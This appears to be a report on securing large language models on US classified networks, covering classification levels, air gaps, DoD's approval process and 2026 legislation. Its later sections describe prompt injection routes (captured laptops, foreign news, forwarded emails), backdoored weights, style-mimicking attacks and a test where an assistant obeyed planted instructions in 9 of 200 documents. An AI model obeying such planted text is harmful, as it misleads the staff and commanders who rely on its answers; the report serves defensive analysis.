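# Securing large language models on classified and contested networks

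## Classified networks, contested conditions and the parts of a language model system

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next small piece of text, and writes by repeating that prediction. The US Department of Defense (DoD), which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025, now runs these models on networks that hold secret and top secret information. It wants them to digest data, follow events and help commanders decide. An enemy has reason to interfere, because false answers can mislead headquarters staff, and an enemy who controls the model can learn much of what the staff know.

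### Classification levels and their networks

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) set three levels of classification, ranked by the harm a leak could do. Officials mark information Confidential if they can reasonably expect its unauthorised disclosure to damage national security, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect "exceptionally grave damage". They must be able to identify or describe that damage, and when in significant doubt they must choose the lower level. The order also lets them classify the vulnerabilities of systems that bear on national security, which is one reason the public record on this subject has gaps.

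Two of the order's smaller rules matter for language models. Anyone who summarises classified material must carry its markings over to the new document. Officials may also classify a compilation of unclassified items if together the items reveal a connection that none of them reveals alone. Summarising and compiling are much of what analysts want from a language model, so its output can need a higher marking than any of its inputs. DoD hopes that AI can help with the marking too. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reported in October on a trial of AI for managing classification.

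Each broad level of sensitivity has its own network. DISA's *Network Services*, an archived list from the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs DoD's shared networks, pairs them up:

- NIPRNet carries sensitive but unclassified data.
- SIPRNet carries secret data.
- JWICS carries top secret data and "sensitive compartmented information", meaning intelligence that even a person with a top secret clearance may open only with separate approval.

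An office that works at several classification levels keeps a separate network for each, and staff may switch one keyboard and screen between them. SIPRNet is the network closest to combat. DISA's deputy director, Christopher Barnhurst, said that "the 'fight' is fought on SIPRNet" (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon's secret communications network to get upgrade from Booz Allen*). JWICS began as a network for the intelligence community, and its use has grown greatly since then, according to a War Department news page.

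Large models need a lot of computing power, and DoD gets much of it from commercial cloud companies. DISA assigns cloud services an impact level (IL) based on the type of information and the harm that would follow if someone read it, altered it or made it unavailable. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) has four levels, with no IL1 or IL3. In the table, "controlled unclassified information" means unclassified material that law or policy still restricts.

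| Grade | Information | How the service connects |
|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Unclassified, outside the controlled category | Through the provider's own internet connection |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information | Through a DoD access point, with DoD monitoring |
| IL5 | Controlled unclassified information that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | As for IL4 |
| IL6 | Classified, up to Secret | Only in DoD or federal government clouds that stand alone or connect to secret networks |
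| IL7 | Anything above Secret, in common usage | No public definition |

DISA's guide stops at IL6 and leaves missions above Secret to other DoD policies, so the last row does not come from DISA. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls IL7 "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems", though DoD uses the label in its own announcements. An outsider can therefore look up at least an outline of DISA's requirements for an IL6 service, but has nothing equivalent for IL7.

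### Air gaps, and what has to cross them

Classified networks have no direct connection to the public internet. This separation is usually called an air gap, though the strict sense of the term is narrower than everyday use. Under the glossary definition in synac's *air gap*, data can cross only by hand, as when a person carries a disk between two computers on opposite sides of a room. People who work with such systems call the protected side the high side and the more open side the low side.

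Carrying disks is slow, so governments also use cross domain solutions. The US standards institute's *cross domain solution* (NIST) defines one as a controlled interface for manually or automatically accessing or moving information between security domains. In practice, it is one or more devices that check data before passing it on. The National Security Agency oversees these devices across the US government through its *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*. A network with automatic transfers is well separated from the outside but still connected to it, so it doesn't meet the strict definition of an air gap.

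A language model depends on transfers into the classified network more than most software does, starting with the transfer of the model itself. Keating (2026), in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, reported that an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, in May 2025 with armed security, carrying the model in locked metal briefcases (quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*). By that August, OpenAI's o3 model was running there on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). The briefcases protected the model from theft in transit, but they could not protect the laboratory from any flaw or hidden behaviour already in the model.

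Software on an isolated network cannot download its own updates, so administrators must download and install them by hand. TechTarget's *air gapping* lists this among the reasons air gaps fall short, because the software becomes outdated if administrators grow lax. Each import could let in hostile code, but delaying it leaves known faults open for longer.

Documents are an even harder problem because they arrive continuously. Intelligence work consists largely of reading what other people, including enemies, have written, so analysts need foreign news articles, intercepted messages and captured files on the high side. A guard can check a file for malicious code, but it has no comparable way to detect whether a paragraph of ordinary prose is false or was written for a model to read.

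Security also has to account for the people who are already inside the network. Even the physical edge of a secret network needs constant upkeep. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Followup Audit on the Military Departments' Security Safeguards Over SIPRNET Access Points* (2019) examined whether the Army, Navy and Air Force had corrected problems from earlier audits and so improved the physical and logical safeguards at SIPRNET access points.

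### What DoD has deployed

On 1 May 2026 DoD announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks at IL6 and IL7. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, and states the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use". SpaceX is on the list because it now includes xAI, the maker of the Grok models. The companies supply different things. Emil Michael, DoD's chief technology officer, described a mix of open-source models, proprietary models and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. One working system may therefore depend on several suppliers.

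An agreement also does not mean that a system is running. Breaking Defense reported that some of the companies already had contracts that day while others were still settling details, and that DoD gave no date for when the models would be available. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* adds that officials intended to extend GenAI.mil, DoD's general-purpose AI platform, to both classified levels.

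Language models had reached these networks well before May. Anthropic's Claude was in use there as part of Maven, a military toolkit from the software company Palantir. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had each signed a contract in July 2025, worth up to $200 million, to build prototypes, which became the basis of the tools now on classified networks. DoD has since been removing Anthropic's models after a dispute over terms of use. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael said in September 2026 that the removal was about 90% complete and that Maven users were working with newer versions of ChatGPT and with Grok.

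It is much harder to find out how well these systems are protected. In July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked DoD for the full contract language and its methods of testing and comparing models. In the same letter, Warren (2026) complained that DoD had given Congress no meaningful account of its testing and safeguards, and noted that Reflection had not yet released any model publicly. Biddle's outlet, The Intercept, had to sue to obtain contract documents and received more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. One of the contracts covers OpenAI's deployment on a classified network.

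### The parts of the system

The model is only one component of what an analyst uses. At the centre are the weights, the learned numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that make up the model. They sit in a file, and whoever has the file can run, copy or alter the model. A server loads the weights into the memory of specialised chips and does the arithmetic. It cuts the incoming text into tokens (short words or parts of words), calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. In symbols, each step computes

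p(next token | all earlier tokens, weights).

The bar means "given". Apart from some randomness in how tokens are picked, the output depends on the terms to the right of the bar. So an attacker who wants different output has to change the earlier tokens, change the weights, or tamper with the software that does the calculation and passes on the result.

The earlier tokens come from several places. The operator writes standing instructions, often called a system prompt, which go before every conversation and tell the model what its job is and what to refuse. A retrieval store holds documents that the model never saw in training, such as last night's patrol reports. The application searches the store and adds the most relevant passages beside the question. Tools let the model query a database, run code or send a message, and a model with tools is called an agent. Logs record inputs and outputs.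 The last part is the user, whose typing is input like the rest.

The server joins all of this into a single sequence of tokens. Developers train models to give the operator's instructions more weight than a retrieved document, but this is a learned tendency. Nothing in the arithmetic guarantees that the model will treat one stretch of text as an instruction and another as evidence.

### One question, from start to finish

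Suppose an analyst on SIPRNet wants to know which bridges on a northern supply route can carry a 60-tonne vehicle. The steps in this example are typical.

1. The analyst logs on with an identity card and types the question. A thief with the card and its code could do the same, and so could a cleared colleague with bad intentions.
2. The application adds the standing instructions. An administrator can rewrite these, as can anyone who has stolen an administrator's password, and the change reaches every user at once.
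3. The application searches the retrieval store and finds an engineers' survey, a patrol report and a translated article from a local newspaper. An enemy who guesses that analysts collect that newspaper could plant an article with a false load limit in it, or with a sentence addressed to the model.
4. The server joins everything together and runs the model. A flaw in the server software could let an intruder into the machine. If someone tampered with the weights before delivery, they may contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a certain trigger appears in the text.
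5. The model may call a tool, for instance to look up the route in a map database or to file a request with the unit that plans convoys. From here on, a planted sentence can cause an action as well as a wrong answer.
6. The answer appears, with three bridges in it. The analyst copies them into a report and marks the report Secret. Checking the survey would catch a false load limit, and the analyst asked the model partly to save that time.
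7. The logs store the question, the passages and the answer. For a spy they are a prize, because they show in one place what the headquarters is planning and what it does not know. An intruder who can edit them can also hide the other six steps.

### Manipulation and takeover

The planted newspaper article is a case of manipulation because it changes what the model writes, although the enemy has no account, password or machine on the network. Takeover means lasting power to direct the model, its agents or the computers they run on. An intruder who becomes administrator of the server has that power and can replace the model's weights, rewrite the standing instructions and read every question until somebody notices.

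The two call for different defences. Conventional network security concentrates on preventing takeover by keeping strangers out of machines and limiting what each account may do. It was not designed to judge whether a document that arrived by the proper route, in a permitted format, was written to steer its reader.

The border between them is not sharp. An agent that can edit files may follow a planted sentence and change its own standing instructions, which turns a single manipulation into something close to a takeover. A backdoor is also hard to classify, since anyone who can slip the trigger into a document can activate the hidden behaviour without access to the server. Theft of the weights, or of secrets in the logs, fits neither term and is a separate harm.

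Yorkman and Reith (2025), in *Cybersecurity Challenges and Mitigations for LLMs in DoD Applications*, instead group the risks by source. They attribute data leakage and misinformation to the model's own weaknesses, and prompt manipulation and data poisoning to an adversary. In practice, the two groups can be hard to tell apart. Language models make mistakes and leak data even without an adversary, so an error such as naming the wrong bridge is weak evidence of an attack, and a careful attacker can make the effects of an attack look like ordinary errors.

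### Who the attackers are

The outside intruder works remotely and starts with no access. Separating a classified network from other networks hinders this attacker more than any other, since every step of the attack needs a way across the gap. The easiest way is to plant text, because the defenders carry it across themselves.

Insiders already have a clearance, an account and knowledge of what is worth taking. They can include a cloud provider's staff as well as soldiers and civil servants. DISA counts unauthorised access by the provider's staff as an insider threat and cites it, along with outside hackers, as a reason for DoD to hold the keys that encrypt its stored data. It also requires administrators at IL4 and above to be US citizens, nationals or "U.S. persons", a legal category that includes permanent residents. Encrypting stored data hinders both kinds of attacker, but it doesn't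 protect the data while the model is running, because an ordinary server must decrypt the text and the weights before it can compute with them.

A tampered supplier is a company whose product an enemy has altered before delivery. The company may be loyal and unaware of the change. The product could be the weights, a chip, or one of the free software libraries on which nearly every AI system depends. Suppliers also stay involved after delivery. Biddle found that all four of the 2025 contracts contain an "information sharing" clause that sets up a two-way exchange of data between the company and the military. This exchange may well improve the tools, but it also exposes DoD to any security weaknesses in the companies' own offices and laboratories.

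The enemy on the battlefield can do things that no hacker can, such as jam a radio link, shell a data centre or take a computer from an abandoned vehicle. The enemy is also best placed to feed the system false observations, by building a decoy that a patrol reports in good faith.

A serious state opponent can use all of these together. For example, it might recruit an insider to find out which documents the retrieval store takes in, then write a document that the store will accept.

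### Contested conditions

Military writers call an environment contested when an enemy is trying to jam, penetrate, deceive or capture the systems in use there. A data centre in Virginia faces attempts to penetrate it every day, but nobody is trying to jam its cables or capture the building.

The same bridge question could come up at a brigade command post 20 kilometres behind the front. The post runs a smaller model on a server in the back of a truck because it cannot count on a link to the large one at home. Enemy jamming cuts the satellite connection for hours at a time, so the retrieval store is out of date and security updates have not arrived. Reports still arrive by radio, including some from a unit whose radio the enemy captured that morning. The staff are tired and have minutes to choose a bridge. If they have to withdraw quickly, they may leave the truck behind, and the enemy will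 get the model's weights, the documents and the logs unless someone has wiped the server.

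## How a language model is approved for a classified network

No computer system may run on a DoD network until a senior official, called the authorising official, has accepted its remaining risk in writing. This written acceptance is called an authorisation to operate (ATO). The rule applies to all systems, including AI systems, whether the server is in Virginia or in the back of a truck.

The official signs near the end of the Risk Management Framework, a procedure that DoD requires under Instruction 8510.01. The framework is older than today's language models, so DoD (2025) issued version 2 of its *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* in July 2025 to adapt the framework to them. Much of the public information about approving a language model for a secret network comes from this 47-page guide.

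### The seven steps

The steps are prepare, categorise, select, implement, assess, authorise and monitor.

To prepare, the system's owner works out what the system is for, who is responsible for it and what information it will hold. At this stage, DoD stresses listing the types of information and tracing each type from arrival to deletion. A payroll system holds a few known types, but a language model with a retrieval store may hold anything that anybody files, so its list is harder to write and goes out of date sooner.

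The owner categorises the system by rating it low, moderate or high for confidentiality (who can read the information), integrity (who can alter it) and availability (whether it is there when somebody needs it). Each rating depends on whether a failure would do limited, serious or severe harm. These rules come from CNSSI 1253, an instruction from the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for such systems across the US government. The three ratings stay separate, so there are 27 possible combinations. Civilian agencies instead apply the highest of the three to the whole system.

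The team selects the system's security controls, which are numbered safeguards from an official catalogue. AC-6, for example, is "least privilege", the rule that an account gets no more access than its work needs. CNSSI 1253 lists the controls for each level of each rating, and those that match the system's ratings form its baseline. The team then tailors the baseline by adding or dropping controls, and it must record every deviation in the system's security plan. Since October 2023, DoD organisations have had to take their controls from CNSSI 1253 for all their systems, including those that are not national security systems.

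Engineers then implement the controls, and an assessor checks whether they work. The authorising official reads the resulting file and approves the system, approves it with conditions, or refuses. Any unfixed weakness goes into a plan of action and milestones, with a date for fixing it.

Monitoring, including a review of the controls at least once a year, lasts as long as the system runs. The ratings can change in that time. DoD recommends that owners keep checking an AI system's output, because it may contain types of information that nobody considered at the start.

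### The servers need an authorisation and the model does not

The guide's central idea is to divide an AI system into two parts. The infrastructure layer is the servers, storage, network connections and security tools that host the model. It goes through all seven steps and needs an ATO. DoD says that "AI models do not need an ATO". The model instead goes through a shorter process called Assess Only, which DoD uses for technology that is only a component of a larger system.

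Assess Only produces a file of evidence. For a model, this file should include where DoD got it, how the developer trained it, the results of scans and security tests, a record of changes, and a software bill of materials (a list of the software parts inside a product). The team adds this file to the infrastructure's evidence file. An assessor reviews the two together, and the authorising official makes one decision covering both the model and the infrastructure.

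The split makes sense because a file of weights does nothing until a machine loads it, so the machine is the natural place to control who can use the model and what it can reach. The model can rely on the guards, logons and network filters around it, which engineers call inheriting controls. Two offices can also share evidence about a model instead of each collecting it.

The split also makes models easy to replace. Adding one to an approved system "will typically not require a new system authorization", though the authorising official makes the final decision, and a change in the level of risk should lead to a new one. This is sensible for ordinary software components, but with a language model it is hard to tell whether the risk has changed. A new version may run on the same servers under the same name, yet respond quite differently to a sentence that an enemy has planted in a document.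 Test results for the old version are a poor guide to how the new one will respond.

Where the model runs determines which authorisation file it belongs in. On DoD's own servers, the owner takes the hardware through the full framework. In a commercial cloud, the owner follows DISA's cloud requirements and can build on a provisional authorisation that DISA has already given the provider. If the model runs on a small computer in the field, the evidence about the model goes into that computer's authorisation file or, if the computer has no authorisation of its own, into the file of the larger system it belongs to.

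### The threats and controls in Appendix B

Appendix B of the guide lists threats to AI systems and the controls that teams should consider against them. DoD took most of the threats from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI maintained by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government. The catalogue's entries are based on real attacks and on demonstrations by red teams, who attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points.

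The appendix covers four phases of a system's life. The counts of controls below include "enhancements", the numbered additions to a basic control.

| Phase | Threats | Controls | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and purchase | An enemy tampers with hardware, data, software or the model before delivery | 15 | SR-4, provenance; SR-9, tamper resistance |
| Development | Poisoned training data or model; unauthorised access; faulty configuration; use of the training data to build a substitute model | About 200 | SI-7, integrity checks; CM-5(4), two people to approve a change; CA-8, penetration testing |
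| Deployment and use | 23 entries, among them copying the model, extracting data through its answers, evasion, injection and denial of service | About 120 | AC-6, least privilege; SI-10, input validation; SI-15, output filtering |
| Monitoring | Evasion; floods of junk data; queries meant to run up costs | 5 | CA-7, continuous monitoring; RA-5, vulnerability scanning |

The appendix matches threats to controls only by phase. A team worried about injection attacks on a deployed model will find "Injection Attacks" listed without a definition among 23 entries, followed by about 120 controls for the whole phase, with no indication of which ones address injection. Some of the 23 entries, such as "Discover Model Family" and "Verify Attack", are stages in an attacker's preparation rather than harms. DoD calls the appendix "a reasonable starting point", which seems fair.

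Separate columns show whether a control belongs to the infrastructure, the model or both. The main addition in version 2 is the controls for models, which the first version, of July 2024, lacked. Some assignments are odd. For example, the password rules appear under the model rather than the infrastructure, although a file of weights has no passwords. Perhaps DoD assumed that the servers would get those rules from their ordinary baseline.

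The same assumption would explain why the list for deployed systems omits all the controls on audit logs and SI-7, the check that nobody has altered the software. The list for development includes both. A deployed server should still get them from its baseline, but a team that worked from the appendix alone would miss the safeguards that reveal an intruder editing the logs or swapping the weights.

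Most of these controls also predate language models. Input validation works well when a developer can specify valid input, such as a date or a number between 1 and 100. A language model accepts ordinary prose, so a newspaper article with a planted instruction in it passes as valid. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection, a term the guide does not use. A team can still file its defences under SI-10, but the authorising official cannot tell from the control number whether they work.

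### A document assistant on a secret network

Suppose a logistics headquarters wants an assistant that answers questions from the headquarters' files, such as which bridges can carry a 60-tonne vehicle. The assistant will serve 400 staff and run a downloaded model on servers in the headquarters' machine room, which are connected to SIPRNet. It can only search the files and write answers. The approval procedure described here follows DoD's guide.

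The team rates confidentiality high, because the files and logs together show what the whole headquarters is planning. It rates availability low, because the staff can go back to searching by hand. Integrity is harder to rate. A false load limit could send a vehicle onto a bridge that can't hold it, but the staff are supposed to check the engineers' survey before they route a convoy, so the team rates it moderate. An assessor might object that tired people skip such checks.

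**Selecting controls.** The team starts from the CNSSI 1253 baseline for high, moderate and low, and checks Appendix B for additions. AC-3 and AC-4 govern which documents can reach which user. SR-4 requires a record of where the model came from. To meet SI-7, the server compares the weights with a digital fingerprint from the supplier each time it loads them. IR-9 covers what to do if somebody files a top secret document by mistake. The team drops AC-18, on wireless access, because the machine room has none, and records the reason in the security plan.

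**Implementing and assessing.** Administrators set up the servers from DoD's configuration checklists and scan them for known flaws, while data scientists collect the evidence on the model. The scan finds a critical flaw in the software that runs the model. The administrators install a patch, and the data scientists then have to test the model again in case the patch has affected the model's behavior.

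The assessor also asks for an attack test. The request has a basis in Appendix B, which includes penetration testing for models in development, but the guide doesn't specify the test or a pass mark. The team hides instructions in 200 documents, and the assistant follows the instructions in 9 of them. The assessor also finds a fault in the logs. Neither problem can be fixed before the planned start, so both go into the plan of action.

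| Weakness | Protection in the meantime | Milestones |
|---|---|---|
| An administrator can edit the logs without leaving a trace | The server copies its logs every hour to a machine that its administrators cannot reach | Install the supplier's fix within 90 days, test it, close the entry |
| The assistant obeyed planted instructions in 9 of 200 test documents | The assistant has no tools; every answer links to its sources; only named staff can add documents from outside | Repeat the test on every new model and report the result; no closing date |

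A plan of action suits the first weakness well but the second badly, because DoD expects owners to close the risks they track, and nobody can say when a language model will stop following instructions in planted text altogether. A 4.5% success rate for attacks may also look safer than it is. If each planted document has an independent 4.5% chance of working, an enemy who plants 20 has about a 60% chance (1 − 0.955²⁰) that at least one will work.

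The authorising official can refuse, or can accept the remaining risk and justify that in the plan. In this case, the official approves the assistant for a year on the conditions that it gets no tools and that its store takes documents only from US and allied forces. The second condition excludes local newspapers, including some useful reports about roads, but it also removes the enemy's easiest way to plant text in the store.

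**Monitoring.** Four months later the supplier releases a better model. The team takes it through the Assess Only process, repeats the attack test and adds the results to the file, and the servers keep their authorisation. Then the staff ask to let the assistant file convoy requests by itself. An attacker could then dispatch trucks with a planted sentence, so a moderate integrity rating is no longer justified. The team should raise it to high, and the authorising official has good reason to start a new authorisation.

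### What the guide leaves open

The document is guidance. DoD's organisations must obey the instructions it cites, but they choose which items in Appendix B are "appropriate and feasible", and each sets its own tolerance for risk. Two headquarters could therefore decide differently about the same 9 failures in 200. The guide does not apply retroactively to systems already in operation, but DoD encourages owners to use it when they upgrade and expects them to apply it in their annual reviews.

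DoD's guide deliberately omits several subjects. One is zero trust, an approach in which a network checks every request, including those from users and machines already inside it. DoD reasons that zero trust protects data whether or not AI is involved. The guide also hardly distinguishes between classification levels. Systems that handle sensitive compartmented information must follow existing DoD and intelligence community policies, some of which are not public. As with DISA's cloud rules, less information is publicly available above the Secret level.

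The most important omission for language models may be the model's behaviour. DoD leaves performance expectations to a separate Responsible AI Toolkit from its Chief Digital and AI Office, and states that authorising officials "are not responsible for model performance", although performance figures should inform their decisions. Performance and security are fairly easy to separate for a firewall, but a language model that obeys an instruction planted in the text it reads has failed at both, and each office could reasonably think that the other is testing for this.

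DoD also concedes that there is "no one-size-fits-all answer" to how much evidence is enough. The guide calls for testing AI in a realistic contested environment, but the authorising official must decide what result to accept.

### The defence act for fiscal 2026

Congress has begun to fill some of these gaps. Four sections of its annual defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, deal directly with securing AI.

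U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to issue a cybersecurity policy for all of DoD's AI. The policy must cover prompt injection by name, along with jailbreaks (wording that gets a model past its refusals), tampering, data leaks, copying of the model, supply chain attacks, and "model serialization attacks", which hide hostile code in the file that stores a model. It must also set standards for testing and monitoring. The Secretary must also review DoD's current practice and report the gaps to Congress, including the risks from AI software that staff use without permission.

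U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for companies that build, store or host AI for DoD, and then write it into DoD's purchasing rules. Under its strictest requirements, contractors must protect their systems about as well as the government protects national security systems. The framework must cover insider threats, poisoned data and theft, and the Secretary must weigh its benefits against how much it would slow AI down.

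Congress wanted this framework to build on existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, under which DoD checks its contractors' security. DoD suspended the second phase of that scheme in July 2026 and began reviewing the whole programme (Lopez, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, 2026). In October a task force was still setting out short- and medium-term fixes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

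U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) created a team under DoD's Chief Digital and AI Officer to write a standard method for assessing both the performance and the security of models. This could close the gap between the two offices. DoD must then use the method on every "major" AI system. The definition of "major" includes having at least 500 users a year, so the document assistant, with 400, would be exempt. In *The NDAA* (2026), Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold criticise this threshold because some of the most powerful systems, in the most consequential uses, may have very few users. They also point out that Congress left terms such as "governance structures" undefined.

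*FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (U.S. Congress, 2025) directs the National Security Agency (NSA) to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by hostile states.

| Section | What is due | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1512 | DoD-wide AI security policy | 16 June 2026 |
| 1512 | Report to Congress on current practice | 31 August 2026 |
| 1513 | Framework for contractors | None |
| 1513 | Progress update to Congress | 16 June 2026 |
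| 1533 | Assessment team in place | 1 June 2026 |
| 1533 | Lead organisations for each area of use | 1 January 2027 |
| 1533 | Standard assessment method | 1 June 2027 |
| 1533 | Assessments of major systems complete | 1 January 2028 |
| 6601 | NSA guidance | None |

Searches up to early December 2026 found no public text of the section 1512 policy or of the report. A month after the policy was due, DoW CIO's *Library*, the public list of policies from DoD's chief information officer, still listed the Tailoring Guide and Instruction 8510.01 but nothing under section 1512. DoD may still have met the deadline. Some memoranda on the list can be opened only with a government access card, and the report is for two committees of Congress, which need not publish it.

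A related DoD instruction took effect on 8 September. It requires developers to treat AI-written code as "unverified input" and to file a record of the models they used (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). But it covers software development, a much narrower subject than section 1512.

The framework for contractors seems to have been unfinished in July 2026, when Basumallik and colleagues described it as still to come. The deadline for the progress update had passed by then, as the Washington Examiner's *Binders won't stop bullets* noted. The NSA may issue its guidance at a classified level, so the public may never see it.

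### The case for faster approval

Many people in and around DoD think the main fault of the approval process is that it is slow. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls federal cybersecurity compliance a major barrier between the best American technology and the soldiers who need it. DoD's leaders agree. When the Department of War announced a new Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct in September 2025, it criticised the old framework for "static checklists and manual processes" that slowed the delivery of secure systems and left them vulnerable anyway.

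The Construct has five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operations. It changes less than the announcement suggests, since a chart in DoD CIO's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct* places all seven steps of the old framework inside the new phases, with authorisation under "onboard". The main change is in how DoD gathers evidence. Automated tools are to report on each system continuously, replacing occasional inspections, and a watch officer can disconnect a system that shows a high risk. Offices are also to reuse each other's assessments. Kirsten Davies, DoD's chief information officer, has said the overhaul is under way, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway*.

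The pressure for speed increased in January 2026, when the Department of War (2026), in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, told its AI office to get the newest models into use within 30 days of their public release. The memorandum lists ATOs, testing and certification among the areas with "blockers" to eliminate, and states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It also sets up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. That includes the requirements in the Tailoring Guide and Instruction 8510.01, but not those in the sections of the defence act. Programme managers now have to satisfy both the memorandum and the act, a problem Courtney addresses in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*.

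There is a strong case for approving the servers quickly. An inspection describes a system on one day, and the system starts to change the next. Software can check continuously for missing patches, accounts with too much access and settings that have drifted, and it does this better than a person with a checklist once a year. An office that waits a year for approval may also spend that year on older, less secure software.

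These arguments carry over poorly to the model. Automated tools detect known flaws in code well, but a model's tendency to obey a sentence planted in its input lies in the weights, and at present the practical way to measure it is to attack the model and count the failures. A dashboard can show every check as passed for an assistant that fails in 9 of 200 attacks. The old paperwork would not have caught this either. A complete file shows that people followed the process, but it is weak evidence that a model resists attack.

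Fast approval can leave too little time to run such tests. Thirty days is enough for a standard attack test with an agreed pass mark, if one exists. The method required by section 1533 might provide such a test, but it isn't due until June 2027. Companies release new models several times a year, so if the headquarters in the example kept to the 30-day rule, its assistant could be on its third or fourth model by then, each approved on whatever tests the local team had thought to run.

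## Hostile instructions hidden in documents

The assessor in the logistics example was testing for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants hostile instructions in text that a model reads. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, has ranked it first in every edition of its list for language model applications since 2023. According to *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), most researchers now think defenders can contain the problem but not solve it, and OpenAI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have said so publicly.

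### Why a model confuses instructions with data

Database programmers faced a similar problem in the 2000s. Attackers typed database commands into web forms, and the database ran them. Programmers solved this by fixing the structure of each command before adding the visitor's text, so that the database always treated the text as a value. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains why the same solution does not work for language models. A database language has a grammar that lets software tell a command from a value. Ordinary prose has no such grammar, so "leave out the survey" has the same form whether it appears in a user's request or in a document.

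Developers try to make up for this by labelling each stretch of text as coming from the operator, the user, a retrieved document or the model's own earlier reasoning. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether the model keeps these labelled sources distinct internally. They wrapped the same passages of web text in each of five labels and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the model's internal activity which label a passage carried. Because only the labels differed, the probe could learn only their effect.

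The researchers then put an entire conversation about gardening under the user's label. Despite that label, the parts written in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85%, and as user text with only 2%.

This is a serious weakness, because an enemy who writes a document chooses its style. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak secrets, the success rate rose from 2% when the probe measured the least confusion to 70% when it measured the most. Ye and colleagues also rewrote attacks that imitated a model's reasoning, keeping the argument but removing the characteristic phrasing, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The probes need access to a model's internals, so they give no direct evidence about proprietary models, but attacks in the same style also worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 models, though less often.

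### Jailbreaking and indirect injection

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking, two terms people often confuse, by who is attacking whom. In a jailbreak, the user works against the model's designer, usually to get an answer the designer trained the model to refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider works against the user. The two overlap somewhat, because a user can also type text that overrides the operator's standing instructions, which researchers call direct injection. Indirect injection arrives in something the model reads, such as a web page or an email.

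On a classified network, the attacker is harder to identify after an indirect injection than after jailbreaking or direct injection. Those two attacks require an account, so the culprit is a cleared user or somebody with a stolen card, and the logs record which account entered the prompt. With indirect injection, the account in the logs belongs to an innocent analyst who asked a reasonable question. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not help much, since the planted instruction may be harmless in itself, such as an instruction to shorten a summary by leaving out the section on maintenance.

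### How planted text reaches an isolated network

The public record seems to contain no case of a planted instruction reaching a model on a classified network, so the three routes described here are inferred from how such networks take in documents.

A captured laptop can carry hostile instructions onto a secret network. After a patrol seizes the laptop, technicians copy the disk, scan it for malicious code and pass the files through a cross domain solution to the network, where a team loads them into a retrieval store. A hostile instruction in one of the files survives every step because it is only text. An enemy who expects to lose laptops could put the same file on all of them.

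Intelligence agencies collect foreign news in bulk, and some of it already contains injections meant for other readers. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 injections, or about one per 100,000 addresses. They also cite Google's finding that malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. An agency that imports a million pages might therefore bring in about ten injections without anyone having targeted it. If a language model translates the articles first, it is exposed too.

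An enemy can use a forwarded email to get hostile instructions onto a classified network. The enemy writes to the public address of an embassy or a contractor, and an officer who finds the message interesting has it moved to the classified network with a note for a colleague. The sender is now a trusted officer, so any defence that bases trust on the sender will also trust the enemy's text.

An air gap still helps. In the EchoLeak case, an attacker could extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the victim clicking on anything. A similar attack on an isolated network would have no path for sending the data out. The enemy also can't see whether the hidden text worked, which makes it harder to improve. But the enemy can test the text elsewhere, because OpenAI and Google sell public versions of their models and anyone can download an open model.

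### What planted text can do to a model that only reads

The document assistant in the example has no tools, but planted text can still make its answers harmful.

A slanted summary is the simplest case, and it has happened outside the military. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* how some scientists have hidden instructions in their papers asking for a favourable review, in case the reviewer has a language model write it. A militia could hide similar instructions in a document so that a model's summary makes its losses look heavier or its intentions milder than they are.

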